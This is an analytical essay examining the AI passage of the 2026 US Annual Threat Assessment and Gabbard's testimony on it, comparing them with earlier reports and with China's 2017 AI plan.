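# Artificial Intelligence and China in the 2026 US Annual Threat Assessment

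## What the report is and what it says about AI

Each year the US intelligence agencies publish the Annual Threat Assessment, a joint account of the threats they think the country faces. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the CIA, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the other agencies, released the current edition, the *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026), on 18 March 2026. Most of its thirty-odd pages concern drug cartels, migration, terrorism, missiles and regional conflicts, including a war with Iran that had begun less than three weeks earlier. About a page, some 370 words, covers artificial intelligence. Even so, Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) called AI "a major subtheme" of the document.

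### The law, the authors and the hearings

Section 617 of the Intelligence Authorization Act for fiscal year 2021, which became law in December 2020, requires the director of national intelligence to send the assessment to the intelligence and armed services committees of both houses of Congress every year. The provision, now in the U.S. Code under the heading "Annual reports on worldwide threats", sets a deadline of the first Monday in February but names no penalty for lateness. In 2026 the deadline was 2 February. The agencies drew on information up to 14 March, so they were still working on the text long after the deadline, and the public release came more than six weeks after it.

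The National Intelligence Council, a body of senior analysts inside ODNI, drafted the report with all the intelligence agencies and the wider government. It presents a collective position. Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, told viewers of her presentation to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (SSCI) that they were hearing the agencies' assessment and "not my personal views or opinions" (Gabbard, 2026, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to SSCI*).

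Although the assessment is a collective text, it shows the influence of the administration that issued it. The foreword credits President Trump by name with sealing the border with Mexico, and Gabbard told the senators that the order of topics follows the president's National Security Strategy, which puts threats to the homeland first. *ODNI Releases 2026 Threat Assessment* (Wang, 2026), a notice for the legal publication Lawfare, lists the three broad categories that result: homeland, technological challenges and "diverse threat vectors", which includes topics ranging from cyber attacks to Africa. The technological challenges category covers only AI and quantum computing.

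The introduction says the agencies concentrate on threats "primarily during the next year", so any claim about 2030 on the AI page lies well outside their main window, though they acknowledge that attention to the near term may help prevent larger dangers later. It also gives a cutoff of 14 March 2026, so the report does not cover later developments in AI.

Publication coincided with the first of two public hearings. The notice for the Senate Intelligence Committee's *Open Hearing* (2026) lists five witnesses for 18 March: Gabbard; CIA Director John Ratcliffe; FBI Director Kash Patel; Lieutenant General William Hartman, then acting head of both the NSA and US Cyber Command; and Lieutenant General James Adams of the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA). The same five appeared before the House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence the next morning, according to Small Wars Journal's *2026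 Worldwide Threats Hearing* (2026). Members had other pressing subjects to raise besides AI. On the first day, Democratic senators pressed Gabbard about the American and Israeli attacks on Iran, according to PBS's *Gabbard, Patel, Ratcliffe testify in House hearing on national security threats* (2026).

### Likelihood terms and what the public version leaves out

US intelligence analysts try to qualify their predictions with terms such as "probably" or "almost certainly", which stand for ranges of probability. ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually known as Intelligence Community Directive 203, sets out seven of these ranges and gives two permitted terms for each.

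| Probability | Term | Equivalent in the other set |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5% | almost no chance | remote |
| 5–20% | very unlikely | highly improbable |
| 20–45% | unlikely | improbable |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance | roughly even odds |
| 55–80% | likely | probable, probably |
| 80–95% | very likely | highly probable |
| 95–99% | almost certain, almost certainly | nearly certain |

No term stands for 0 or 100 percent. *Words of Estimative Probability*, an essay on the CIA's website, illustrates why with a briefer who says "almost certainly" to mean "a 90-percenter, not a 100". In the 2026 report, the agencies say al-Qa'ida "probably" has between 15,000 and 28,000 members, which, according to the table, means they see a 55 to 80 percent chance that this is right. They also say hostile hackers "almost certainly" will carry on, which means a chance of 95 percent or more.

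The directive distinguishes the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgment, which depends on the evidence and reasoning behind it. An analyst can therefore think an event very likely on thin evidence, and should tell the reader both that it is likely and that the evidence is thin. Analysts may not combine a level of confidence and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

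The 2026 report does not print the scale that links its probability terms to percentages. It also uses both "likely" and "probably", which come from different sets of terms in the directive. The directive requires any product that mixes the sets to carry a disclaimer explaining that the terms are equivalent, and the report has none. In The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick*, a former analyst recalls that only "a tiny percentage" of the thousands of assessments they wrote and edited used the framework. According to the article, analysts use "likely" and "unlikely" because ordinary words work better with customers than fine percentages do. This is one person's recollection, offered in support of a simpler four-step scale, but it is a reason not to treat "probably" in the report as the result of a calculation.

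Directive 203 also asks analysts to identify their sources and describe their quality. There is some justification for leaving this out of the public version, because Section 617 requires an unclassified report and permits a classified annex "only for the protection of intelligence sources and methods". On a plain reading, the judgments belong in the public text and only the evidence behind them may stay secret. The statute also allows the committees to hold a closed session straight after an open hearing to discuss what witnesses could not disclose in public, and the foreword offers policymakers more information "in a classified setting". Neither the report nor ODNI's news release mentions an annex for 2026, so it is unclear whether one exists. Without source descriptions, an outside reader cannot tell whether a claim about Chinese intentions on AI rests on an intercepted conversation, a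 published government plan or both.

Secrecy does not explain every missing source, however. The agencies name no public sources on AI, though elsewhere in the report they cite the Centers for Disease Control for overdose deaths, Customs and Border Protection for border encounters, and the Peace Research Institute of Oslo for the number of armed conflicts.

### The AI passage, claim by claim

In the introduction to the technology chapter, the agencies write that leadership in emerging technologies increasingly defines global power, and that AI and quantum information science are at the center of the competition between "technology powers such as the U.S. and China". They add that both technologies bring new risks that need serious analysis from the outset.

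The passage on AI itself has fifteen sentences and begins by calling AI "a defining technology for the 21st century". The "a" is easy to misquote as "the", but that would be a stronger claim than the agencies make. Their wording leaves room for other defining technologies, most obviously quantum computing. Gabbard kept the "a" in her testimony.

The report's definition of AI closely matches an earlier one from IBM, so it is not original to the intelligence agencies. *What is artificial intelligence (AI)?* (Stryker and Kavlakoglu, 2024), a public explainer on IBM's website, defines AI as technology that lets "computers and machines" simulate six human abilities: learning, comprehension, problem solving, decision making, creativity and autonomy. The report uses the same phrase and the same verb, and it lists the same abilities in the same order, omitting only decision making. In the next sentence,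 both texts describe generative AI with the words "original content such as long-form text, high-quality images" and then mention realistic video and audio. IBM revised its page in June 2026, after the report came out, but an archived copy from December 2025 has the same wording, so IBM cannot have taken it from the report.

Both texts may draw on a third, but the overlap is far too close for chance. It does little harm, since a definition is not an intelligence judgment and IBM's is serviceable. But it shows that part of the passage is general-interest material, and the agencies could have given the attribution that Directive 203 asks for without revealing any secret. The omission is also a little odd, because a few lines later the agencies name faster decisionmaking as one of the things AI has already brought to war.

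Borrowed wording may also explain the passage's examples of generative AI, which are text, images, video and audio, the examples that came to mind in 2024. The passage doesn't mention computer code or AI agents, systems that carry out tasks of many steps with little supervision. This isn't an error, because the words "such as" keep the list open, but code and agents are what a reader concerned with national security would most want to hear about. The agencies' only observation about generative AI is that it has sparked worldwide interest "that shows no signs of slowing", which describes its popularity rather than any threat.

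The agencies then say in a single sentence that it is "essential to make sure that humans maintain control of the machines" and of how people use AI. This is a recommendation, and the agencies do not describe how humans might lose control, estimate how likely that is or name anyone who is failing to keep control. At the end of their paragraph on military and intelligence uses, they also call for "careful human engineering" to reduce the risk of AI autonomy before anyone deploys such systems broadly. This second recommendation is more specific because it concerns the step from development to wide deployment, but the agencies again do not explain what the risk is.

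On economics and strategy, the agencies write that keeping a global leadership role in AI gives the United States "first-mover advantage", the benefit of getting somewhere before competitors. They do not explain what this advantage is for AI, though in the quantum passage they say that an early developer could process secret information quickly and break other countries' encryption. They also write that America's lead in AI and chip design is pushing other powers to build "competitive AI ecosystems of their own", and that the "robust progress" of other powers is already challenging US economic competitiveness and security advantages. These claims assume that the United States is ahead, which the agencies state as a present fact.

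The longest paragraph covers the uses of AI. The agencies predict that AI's impact on all industries and domains "will increase during the coming years". They write that combatants have already used it in recent conflicts to influence targeting and speed up decisions, and they judge this a "significant shift in the nature of modern warfare". They do not name the conflicts, systems or armies behind this large claim. It is also in some tension with their military section, which maintains that the fundamental principles of warfare have not changed, although warfare's character can change while its principles stay the same. The agencies add that AI "has the potential" to help design weapons and other systems, to influence cyber operations on both offense and defense, and to make uncrewed vehicles more autonomous.

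The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment describes only benefits from using AI in intelligence work. According to the assessment, AI lets analysts make sense of immense datasets quickly and generate "novel ideas and insights" on difficult security questions. The assessment does not mention errors or whether analysts used AI to prepare it.

The assessment devotes two sentences to chips. It says advanced semiconductors "underpin the most advanced AI R&D" because they make it possible to train the largest and most expensive models at speeds and scales that might otherwise be out of reach. It adds that chip research and manufacturing demand great precision and take place in only a few regions, so the United States, China and others treat the ability to design and make advanced chips at home as an economic and geopolitical priority. The passage does not mention the US export controls that restrict sales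 of these chips to China. It also omits Taiwan, though a later section warns that a conflict over the island may disrupt US access to semiconductor technology.

China appears by name in three of the fifteen sentences. One is the sentence on making chips at home. The other two close the passage, and they are the ones that people quote:

- China is "the most capable competitor in the AI space". By 2030 it "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader".
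- China is driving adoption of AI "at scale", at home and abroad, with the help of a large talent pool, extensive datasets, government funding and growing international partnerships.

"Most capable competitor" ranks China ahead of Russia, Europe and anyone else chasing the United States, but doesn't indicate how large the gap is between China and the United States. The agencies name no Chinese company or model and give no measure of performance. "Aims to" describes China's intention and is not a forecast that it will succeed. The list of Chinese strengths also leaves out computing power, even though the passage has just explained how much depends on advanced chips.

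None of the fifteen sentences uses a term from the directive's scale. The closest terms are "might" and "has the potential to", neither of which corresponds to a probability range. The agencies also never write that the intelligence community "assesses" something about AI, which is the usual way to introduce a judgment, and they give no level of confidence.

Much of the AI passage describes current conditions, such as the difficulty of making chips, and needs no statement of probability. But several sentences are estimates: that AI's impact will grow in every industry, that the American lead drives other countries' efforts, and that Beijing has a particular goal with a particular date. The discussion of Taiwan a few pages later labels its estimates. There the agencies write that Beijing "probably" will keep seeking to set the conditions for unification short of conflict, and that they assess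 that Chinese leaders have no current plan to invade in 2027. The AI passage has no such labels, so the reader has to guess which statements are estimates. Directive 203 also calls for recurring products to note where their judgments have changed, and the AI passage contains no such note.

### AI in the rest of the report

The report touches on AI three times outside the technology chapter, each time briefly. The foreword pairs it with quantum computing as a technology that the agencies expect to have "a significant impact on national security". In the military section, the agencies predict that uncrewed systems will enable many armed forces to carry out real-time surveillance and targeting, especially when combined with commercial satellite imagery and "AI or machine learning systems". The same section, without using the word AI, describes how autonomous weapons in Ukraine have left each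 side only weeks to adapt.

The third mention, in the overview of China, may be the most informative. The agencies write that Beijing is working faster to make China less dependent on the United States in "sensitive or strategic areas, such as semiconductors and AI". This is the only place in the report where they indicate that China has a weakness in AI. In the AI passage, they describe China as the strongest challenger to the United States and write that it wants to lead within four years, but they do not mention this dependence.

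The cyber section, a full page on hackers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea and on ransomware gangs, does not mention AI, even though the agencies write in the AI passage that the technology could influence both attack and defense. In the section on weapons of mass destruction, the agencies warn that advances in biotechnology could lead to novel biological threats, and they list bioinformatics, synthetic biology, nanotechnology and genomic editing, but not AI. These omissions do not show that the agencies see no danger there. They may hold such judgments in classified form, or they may have left the subject to the AI page.

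### How Gabbard's testimony differs

Gabbard opened both hearings with a statement based on the report, and three versions of it are public. The first is the text ODNI prepared for the Senate, which its news release of 18 March, *DNI Gabbard Releases 2026 Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (ODNI, 2026), reprints and labels "as prepared". The second is the statement she delivered to the senators, which was shorter and in places different. The third is the statement she delivered to the House committee a day later, *DNI Gabbard Opening Statement as Delivered to HPSCI* (Gabbard, 2026), which differs from both. The report and these three versions compare as follows on AI.

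| Claim | Report | Senate, as prepared | Senate, as delivered | House, as delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China is the most capable competitor | yes | yes | yes, as an agency assessment | yes, as an agency assessment |
| China aims to lead by 2030 | yes | yes | no | yes, as an agency assessment |
| "Even if China does completely overtake the U.S." | no | yes | no | no |
| Machines may act against Americans' interests on their own | no | yes | yes | yes |
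| Adopting AI at scale poses risks | for military and intelligence uses | "risks" | "serious risks" | "serious risks" |
| AI will likely accelerate cyber threats | no | yes | yes | yes |
| The US has a first-mover advantage | yes | no | no | no |
| Advanced chips matter for AI | yes | no | no | no |

The strangest item is the clause about China overtaking the United States. In the prepared text it leads into a warning that wide adoption of AI "across the spectrum of usage poses risks". "Even if" should introduce something that would seem to weaken the warning, but a complete Chinese victory in AI would hardly reassure an American audience. The sentence would make sense if it said that adopting AI at scale is risky even if China does *not* completely overtake the United States. A dropped "not" is therefore a plausible explanation, though this is a guess from the wording. The document has other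 signs of haste, such as "Columbia" for Colombia. Gabbard did not speak the clause in either hearing, and nothing in the report corresponds to it, so it would be a mistake to cite it as a forecast by the intelligence agencies that China will win.

Gabbard told the Senate that China was the most capable competitor but left out the 2030 aim, which she restored in the House the next day. The omission cannot have been a retraction, because the report published on the day of the Senate hearing contains the claim. She made other changes to her testimony that day. Her prepared text said that American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear enrichment program and that there had been no efforts since to rebuild it, but she told the Senate that Iran was trying to recover from "severe damage".

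The report and the prepared text state China's rank and its 2030 goal as facts. In the House, Gabbard introduced both with "The IC (intelligence community) assesses". Directive 203 calls for analysts to separate underlying information from judgment, and on this point the spoken version meets the standard better than the written one because it presents China's aim as the agencies' conclusion. It does not, however, give the evidence or a degree of likelihood.

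The testimony goes further than the report on two subjects. All three versions warn of machines that may threaten to "autonomously violate the interests of the American people", which is much more pointed than the report's appeal to keep humans in control. All three also fill the gap in the report's cyber section. Gabbard told both committees that innovation in AI "will likely accelerate" cyber threats, as attackers and defenders alike use it to become faster and more effective, and she gave the example of an extortion campaign from August 2025. "Likely" here means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, and the agencies give no probability range for any AI forecast in the report itself.

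Gabbard no longer heads ODNI. The Senate confirmed Jay Clayton as director on 28 July 2026 in a party-line vote of 51 to 47, according to ABC News' *Senate votes to confirm Jay Clayton as director of national intelligence* (2026).

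## What changed from earlier reports and what was dropped

US intelligence agencies wrote about AI for at least ten years before they called it "a defining technology". In 2016 they worried about accidents, job losses and machines that an enemy could fool. Later they turned to fake media, surveillance and the persecution of dissidents abroad. The 2026 report omits almost all of these concerns and uses milder language about China than the 2025 report did.

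### AI in the reports from 2016 to 2025

James Clapper, then director of national intelligence, gave AI its own entry under "Cyber and Technology", the first subject in his statement to Congress of 9 February 2016. He distinguished "narrow" AI, built for a particular task such as speech recognition, from "general" AI, which would copy many aspects of human thought and was "perhaps still decades away". He expected wider use of AI to bring more openings for cyber attack, better foreign weapons, accidents, disputes over liability, and unemployment.

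Much of the 2016 entry concerned how easily an adversary could deceive an AI system. Clapper pointed to automated trading, where false data and unexpected behavior by algorithms had already caused large swings in the stock market. He wrote that the United States led the world in AI research and that research by foreign states was growing, but he did not name China as a rival in AI. In the 2026 passage, the agencies praise AI as a tool for their own analysts but do not mention unemployment or the deception of American AI systems.

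SecurityWeek's *AI, IoT and Fake News Highlighted as On-going Cyber Threats* picked out AI, internet-connected devices and fake news from the 2017 statement. In 2018 Dan Coats, Clapper's successor, listed AI among disruptive technologies that might upset labor markets and help adversaries build faster and more powerful weapons. He expected regulation to lag behind, according to Digital Watch's *AI featured in the annual threat assessment of the US intelligence community*.

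The January 2019 assessment already covered competition between countries, the main theme of the 2026 passage. NDU Press' *2019 DNI Worldwide Threat Assessment* (2019) quotes its reference to a "global race to develop artificial intelligence". Coda Story reported that Coats was also worried about deepfakes, which are realistic but fake recordings of people, and told lawmakers that they would become harder to handle as machine learning improved.

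| Report | How the agencies treated AI |
|---|---|
| 2016 | Own entry under "Cyber and Technology": deceivable systems, accidents, unemployment |
| 2017 | One of several cyber concerns, with connected devices and fake news |
| 2018 | One of several disruptive technologies: jobs, weapons, slow regulation |
| 2019 | A "global race", and deepfakes |
| 2023 | Automated surveillance and influence operations |
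| 2024 | "Disruptive Technology" section: economic gains, deepfakes, computer viruses, chemical weapons, repression |
| 2025 | Part of the China and Russia chapters: China's 2030 strategy, surveillance, deception, deepfakes |
| 2026 | Own heading under "Technological Challenges": competition with China, war, chips, human control |

By 2023 the agencies' assessment had a section called "Developments in Technology" and another on "digital authoritarianism", governments' use of digital tools to watch and silence people. Avril Haines, then Director of National Intelligence, presented both to Congress. The agencies predicted that foreign states' misuse of digital technology would become "more pervasive, automated, targeted, and complex", and that governments would quickly learn to use automated surveillance for repression. They also reported that in June 2022 China had 173 of the world's most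 powerful supercomputers and the United States had 128. The 2026 AI passage contains no comparison of this kind.

The 2024 report covers the widest range of AI uses of any recent report. ODNI wrote that new machine-learning models were "moving AI into its industrial age". The agencies did not define the phrase, but they described potentially huge economic effects, both for the countries that lead and for those that follow. They listed "rampant deepfakes", AI-generated computer viruses and new chemical weapons as unintended consequences. They also wrote that Chinese researchers had described generative AI as "revolutionary" for drug discovery, because it can predict how a compound will behave in the body and spare scientists laboratory work on compounds that would fail.

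The 2026 report mentions AI in three other places. The 2024 report did so in at least seven, including the foreword and the passages on the Chinese military, Chinese intelligence services and Russian propaganda. *Threat of Novel Tech Featured in Annual US Intelligence Report* (Taylor, 2024) called advances in AI and biotechnology "a major focus" of the 2024 report.

The 2025 report, the first of President Trump's second term, no longer had a separate section on technology and covered AI in the chapters on individual countries. ODNI (2025) wrote that China "almost certainly" had a "multifaceted, national-level strategy" to replace the United States as "the world's most influential AI power by 2030". It also described a boom in Chinese generative AI and called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance.

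These rankings are narrower than "most capable competitor", and an outsider could test at least some of them. In 2026 the agencies kept the goal and the date but dropped the rankings and the words "almost certainly". The two reports don't show whether the agencies had become more certain or had only shortened the sentence.

### Whether the technology chapter is new

The 2023 and 2024 reports already had dedicated sections on technology, headed "Developments in Technology" and "Disruptive Technology" respectively, and in 2016 technology shared the opening section with cyber threats. Kozlowskyj (2026) is therefore wrong to state, in *2026 US Annual Threat Assessment*, a briefing for the Bloomsbury Intelligence and Security Institute (BISI), that the 2026 assessment has a dedicated section on technological challenges "for the first time".

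Technology ranks higher in the report's structure in 2026 than it did in 2024. It now has one of the three main headings. In 2024 it was a section in a part on "contested spaces", within a chapter on transnational issues.

Defense One writes that the 2026 report treats AI "far more prominently" than the 2024 and 2025 reports. That fairly describes the headings, but in 2024 the agencies wrote more about what particular countries do with AI, in more parts of the report, and covered a wider range of AI subjects.

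### What disappeared

The most specific judgment to disappear was the agencies' 2025 statement that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), "probably" planned to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. The PLA would use them to produce "information deception attacks" and fake news, imitate personas and support "attack networks", according to that statement.

Clapper had already written in 2016 that Chinese military doctrine called for transmitting false data and influencing public opinion so that an opponent would miscalculate. In 2025 the agencies described a plan to do this with AI that can produce convincing text in any quantity. In 2026 they discuss AI in war at some length but do not mention the plan.

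The 2026 Annual Threat Assessment also drops the account of Chinese propaganda made with AI. The 2025 assessment reported that in 2024 "pro-China online actors" tried to divide Americans over drug use, immigration and abortion. Their tools were news anchors created with AI and fake social media accounts whose profile pictures also came from AI. It predicted that Beijing would use covert influence more regularly as it adopted AI "to improve its capabilities and avoid detection". The 2024 assessment had described China as only "experimenting with generative AI" for such work, so the two reports together showed a move from experiment to use.

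The 2026 report also omits Russian deepfakes. The 2024 report said Russia was developing fakes that could fool experts, and suggested that people in war zones and unstable countries might be among the most valuable targets. The 2025 report said Russia was using "highly-capable deepfakes" to spread misinformation, run influence operations and "stoke further fear". (Defense One wrote that the 2025 report did not describe the intent behind the deepfakes, but that sentence does so briefly.) The 2026 report lists "disinformation and influence operations" among Russia's "gray zone" tools (hostile acts short of armed conflict), along with cyber attacks and the manipulation of energy markets, but does not connect them with AI.

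Surveillance and repression had been themes for longer. In 2024 the agencies wrote that governments were "likely" to use generative AI for transnational repression, the harassment or persecution of critics who live abroad. They counted at least 74 countries that had contracted with private companies for spyware between 2011 and 2023. They also wrote that China led the world in using surveillance and censorship to monitor its own population. They described accusations of false bomb threats against Chinese expatriates, which led to police investigations, revoked visas and sometimes detention. In 2025 they listed mass surveillance among China's uses of AI and wrote that Beijing sought to suppress its critics in the United States and elsewhere. In the 2026 report, the word "surveillance" refers only to drones and military aircraft.

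In the 2026 report, the agencies also do not discuss interference in American elections, although the November 2026 midterms fell within the year it covers. In 2024 they thought Russia would "probably" try to affect that year's vote and that China might. In 2025 they explained why Moscow considers such efforts worthwhile.

The 2026 report still covers propaganda. It devotes about a page to how Islamist groups recruit online, with short, sensational videos and closed communities that isolate young people. The agencies write that these groups have "shifted attention to executing information operations" after military setbacks, but they do not mention AI there either. At the hearing on the 2024 report, according to Defense One, William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that groups in the Arabian Peninsula had used AI to make videos meant to inspire lone attackers. That example would have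 fit the 2026 section well, and the agencies could have included it without bringing up elections or social media companies.

### Possible reasons for the omissions

Defense One's article, published the day the report came out, noted in its subtitle that disinformation was missing. It contrasted that day's hearing with the one in 2024, where Haines told lawmakers that Russia was using AI tools in its influence efforts in Ukraine. Kozlowskyj identifies two significant omissions. One is disinformation and election interference, and the other is a pair of Chinese intrusion campaigns that the agencies had named a year before. In her view, these omissions make the technological threats seem less urgent than they are. CSO Online's *ODNI to CISOs on threat assessments* (2026), written for corporate security chiefs, also notes that Russian disinformation aimed at the United States is "largely omitted".

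The agencies give no reason in the report for the omissions. Gabbard's appeal to the National Security Strategy explains the order of topics but not what was left out. The agencies come closer to a reason in the foreword, where they advise caution about thinking that "every problem in the world directly threatens us" and stress the need to prioritize. This is a sensible principle, but they do not apply it by name to influence operations or anything else. The 2024 and 2026 introductions also set the same standard for inclusion, "the most direct, serious threats", and the 2024 report included AI-made propaganda under that standard.

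The new layout explains part of the change. Until 2025, most of the material on propaganda was in the country chapters, under headings such as "Malign Influence Activities". In 2026 the agencies broke up those chapters and sorted most threats by type, which removed the headings. The country chapters had also covered hackers, missiles and satellites, and the agencies wrote a new section on each of these that covers all the countries together. They did not write one for influence operations.

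The 2025 report, which covered AI news anchors and deepfakes, also appeared under Trump and Gabbard. The cut came in their second report, so a change of government alone does not explain it either. Defense One places the cut in a longer campaign by the Republican party and the administration, who over two years pressed social media companies to stop moderating content, forced universities to end monitoring programs and closed a State Department office that dealt with the subject. In August 2025, between the two reports, Gabbard announced that she would fold ODNI's own unit for this work, the Foreign Malign Influence Center, into other parts of the office.

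The timing makes a political decision the most plausible explanation, though no public document confirms it. Analysts may also have moved the material into classified briefings, or had less to report because fewer people were collecting it. The record does not support the idea that the agencies reassessed the threat and concluded it had passed. In 2025 they wrote that Russian influence activity would "almost certainly increase in sophistication and volume". If they had reversed such a firm judgment within a year, under their own standards they should have noted the change.

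### How much influence campaigns matter

There is a reasonable case for leaving influence campaigns out, or covering them only briefly, because the earlier reports describe intentions and capabilities but contain almost nothing about results. The agencies wrote in 2024 that TikTok accounts run by a Chinese propaganda arm had "reportedly targeted" candidates of both parties in the 2022 midterms, but did not report that any candidate lost votes. They also gave no audience figures for the AI news anchors. Brett Holmgren, then the State Department's intelligence chief, told the 2024 hearing that generative AI would "lower the barrier" for groups with few resources, but he was talking about how easily propaganda can be made. Propaganda is not much of a threat to national security unless people watch it and believe it.

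In 2025 the agencies judged that Russia probably sees election operations as useful "regardless of whether they affect election outcomes", because creating doubt about the integrity of American elections is one of its core objectives. This somewhat weakens the argument from small effects, since a campaign that changes no votes may still succeed if its goal is general distrust. But distrust also has many domestic causes, and the agencies offered no way to measure how much of it Russia causes.

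Allied officials still treat the problem as serious. The day before the report came out, Kaja Kallas, the European Union's foreign policy chief, told a conference in Belgium that AI had "taken cognitive warfare to the next level", according to Defense One. She was speaking as a politician, and the remark contains no evidence about effects. Defense One itself says that AI-made falsehoods have spread across social media, often with Chinese or Russian support, but this describes their volume and not their effects.

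The argument from small effects also covers only part of what the agencies dropped. It applies to mass persuasion, where a campaign fails if the public ignores it. Repression works on individuals, so a government that uses AI to identify one exiled journalist and threaten her family has done its harm even if no one else hears of it. Military deception may likewise target a single headquarters, where one convincing forgery at the right moment could be enough. Doubts about election propaganda might justify a shorter passage on that subject, but they do not explain why the agencies also dropped surveillance, repression abroad and the PLA's plans for language models.

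### Softer wording on China

The agencies changed their tone on China well beyond AI. The change is clearest where both reports cover the same subject.

| Subject | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| China's aims toward Washington | "greater U.S. deference to China's interests" | no equivalent |
| Chinese military | "most comprehensive and robust military threat" | no equivalent ranking |
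| Economic relations | leaders "appear to be preparing for more economic friction" | Beijing is "prioritizing a productive, stable economic relationship" |
| Fentanyl ingredients | China likely to struggle to restrain its companies | "noticeable improvement", though China remains a primary source |
| Pressure on Taiwan | likely to become stronger | probably to continue, short of conflict |
| US access to chips in a Taiwan conflict | conflict "would disrupt" it | conflict "may disrupt" it |

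The last row shows a small edit to an otherwise unchanged sentence, so it is hard to attribute to the new layout. The edit is also hard to defend, because it is hard to imagine a war over Taiwan that left American chip supplies untouched, and a few lines later the agencies write that technology supply chains would suffer even if the United States stayed out.

ODNI attributes its warmer view of economic relations to the Busan Agreement, which came out of a meeting between Trump and President Xi Jinping in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. It describes only the agreement's terms on drugs. Beijing agreed to halt the flow of fentanyl ingredients to North America, sent a notice to Chinese companies and began to require export licenses for some of the chemicals. The agencies cite the agreement twice more, as proof that China values stable economic ties and as an example of rival powers cooperating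 "for mutual benefit". Promises about drug chemicals are weak support for a judgment about the whole economic relationship, and the agencies give no other evidence for it.

The agencies also take a calmer view of China's partnerships. They write that cooperation among China, Russia, Iran and North Korea makes each of them more dangerous, but that the phrase "adversary alignment" overstates how deep that cooperation is. Small Wars Journal's *2026 Annual Threat Assessment (ODNI)* (2026) nonetheless summarizes the report as describing adversaries who "align capabilities and objectives", which is close to the view the agencies reject.

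CSO Online, the harshest critic, argues that the agencies have "swapped strategic warning for a narrative of economic pragmatism" by folding China into a regional chapter and by emphasizing Busan and the absence of a fixed date for invading Taiwan. It is partly right about the reduced coverage. China had a chapter of about seven pages in 2025 and has fewer than three pages in the Asia section in 2026, but some of the material moved to the sections on cyber, space and missiles.

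The charge that the 2026 assessment is naive about China is less convincing. The agencies repeat almost word for word their earlier judgment that Chinese leaders reduce tension when it helps them "buy time to strengthen" their position. They still call China the most active and persistent cyber threat to American networks. They write that Chinese support substantially strengthens Russia's ability to keep fighting in Ukraine, and they expect China to increase its pressure on Japan during 2026.

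The National Interest (2026) takes a more favorable view of the report, calling it "sharper and more strategically sound" than the intelligence analysis in the administration's own National Security Strategy and National Defense Strategy. The article, which the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, also carries on its website, praises the passages on cyber threats and on the four hostile states. But it complains that the agencies hedge on current hacking operations and on the most likely course of a Taiwan crisis. This tempers CSO Online's account, because it suggests that the agencies took a firmer line on China than the White House did. However, a favorable comparison with the two strategies does not show that the report's softer sentences were justified.

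The best defense of the new tone is that circumstances had changed. If Beijing restricted drug chemicals and wanted a quieter year, analysts were right to report it, and a threat assessment that only grew more alarming would be of little use. But the agencies also cut material that had nothing to do with relations between the two governments. The 2025 report had a box on "China's Challenges", including an aging population, corruption and an acute economic slowdown, which the agencies expected to hold back the country's leaders. The 2026 report has no equivalent, so readers lose evidence of China's weaknesses as well as its hostility.

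The 2026 passage on AI leaves out two points that the agencies made in 2025. They had described China's "aggressive, whole-of-government approach" to technology, which used "licit and illicit means", including theft, and they had discussed the obstacles China faced in making advanced chips. In 2026 they credit China's progress to talent, data, government money and partnerships. Someone who read only the 2026 passage would conclude that China had become the strongest challenger entirely by fair means and without serious difficulty.

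## China's aim to lead in AI by 2030

The main judgment about Chinese AI that the agencies carried over from their 2025 report is that China aims to lead in AI by 2030. Outsiders can check this judgment more easily than most of the others because the Chinese government publishes its plans. Those plans contain a goal for 2030 and plenty of competitive language, but the goal does not mention the United States. Translators disagree about the goal's key phrase, and specialists disagree about whether Beijing wants to overtake America or mainly to use AI at home.

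### What the agencies' wording commits them to

In 2025 the agencies said China "almost certainly" had a national strategy for becoming the most influential AI power, but they did not apply that phrase to the strategy's success. Their judgment would have been wrong if China had only unconnected policies or a national strategy with some other purpose.

In 2026 ODNI wrote only that China "aims to displace the U.S. as the global AI leader by 2030". This is a weaker claim than saying China has a strategy, since a government can have an aim without a strategy for achieving it, but the agencies state it as fact. Either claim could be true even if China is not the leader in 2030.

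The two versions also describe the goal differently, one as influence over AI and the other as leadership. A country can gain influence by supplying cheap models that others build on, or by setting technical standards. A "leader" might be the country with the best models, the best research, the best chips or the most users, and the agencies do not say which they mean. Both versions combine the claim that China wants to reach the top with the claim that it wants to displace the United States, though each claim needs its own evidence.

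### The 2017 plan

The 2030 date most likely comes from the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan, which the State Council, China's cabinet, released on 20 July 2017. The two other major Chinese documents on AI appeared after the US intelligence agencies had already named 2030 in their 2025 report. The agencies may also have had secret sources.

The standard English version is DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), from a project that translates and analyzes Chinese technology policy. The plan has three steps.

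| Year | Level of Chinese AI | Core AI industry | Related industries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | In step with advanced levels worldwide | over 150 billion yuan | over 1 trillion yuan |
| 2025 | Some technologies and applications lead the world | over 400 billion yuan | over 5 trillion yuan |
| 2030 | Theory, technology and applications at world-leading levels | over 1 trillion yuan | over 10 trillion yuan |

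The third step also contains the phrase that much of the argument depends on. In DigiChina's translation, China becomes "the world's primary AI innovation center". CNAS's *China’s AI Agenda Advances* (2018), a commentary from a Washington think tank, uses "premier" instead of "primary". But Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025* (2017), from a Chinese business news outlet, uses "a major center".

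The Chinese adjective, *zhuyao*, can mean either "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles to show which is meant. Several countries can be major centers at once, but only one can be the main center. If China became the main center, the United States would lose that position, even though the plan never mentions the United States.

Other parts of the plan support each translation. The State Council wanted China to occupy the "commanding heights of AI technology" and to build a "first-mover advantage", which the American agencies now say the United States has. Both aims favor "primary". But the same list of goals for 2030 includes only an "important impact" on international AI research, which is a modest aim for a country that expects to dominate the field. More than one country can also reach "world-leading levels".

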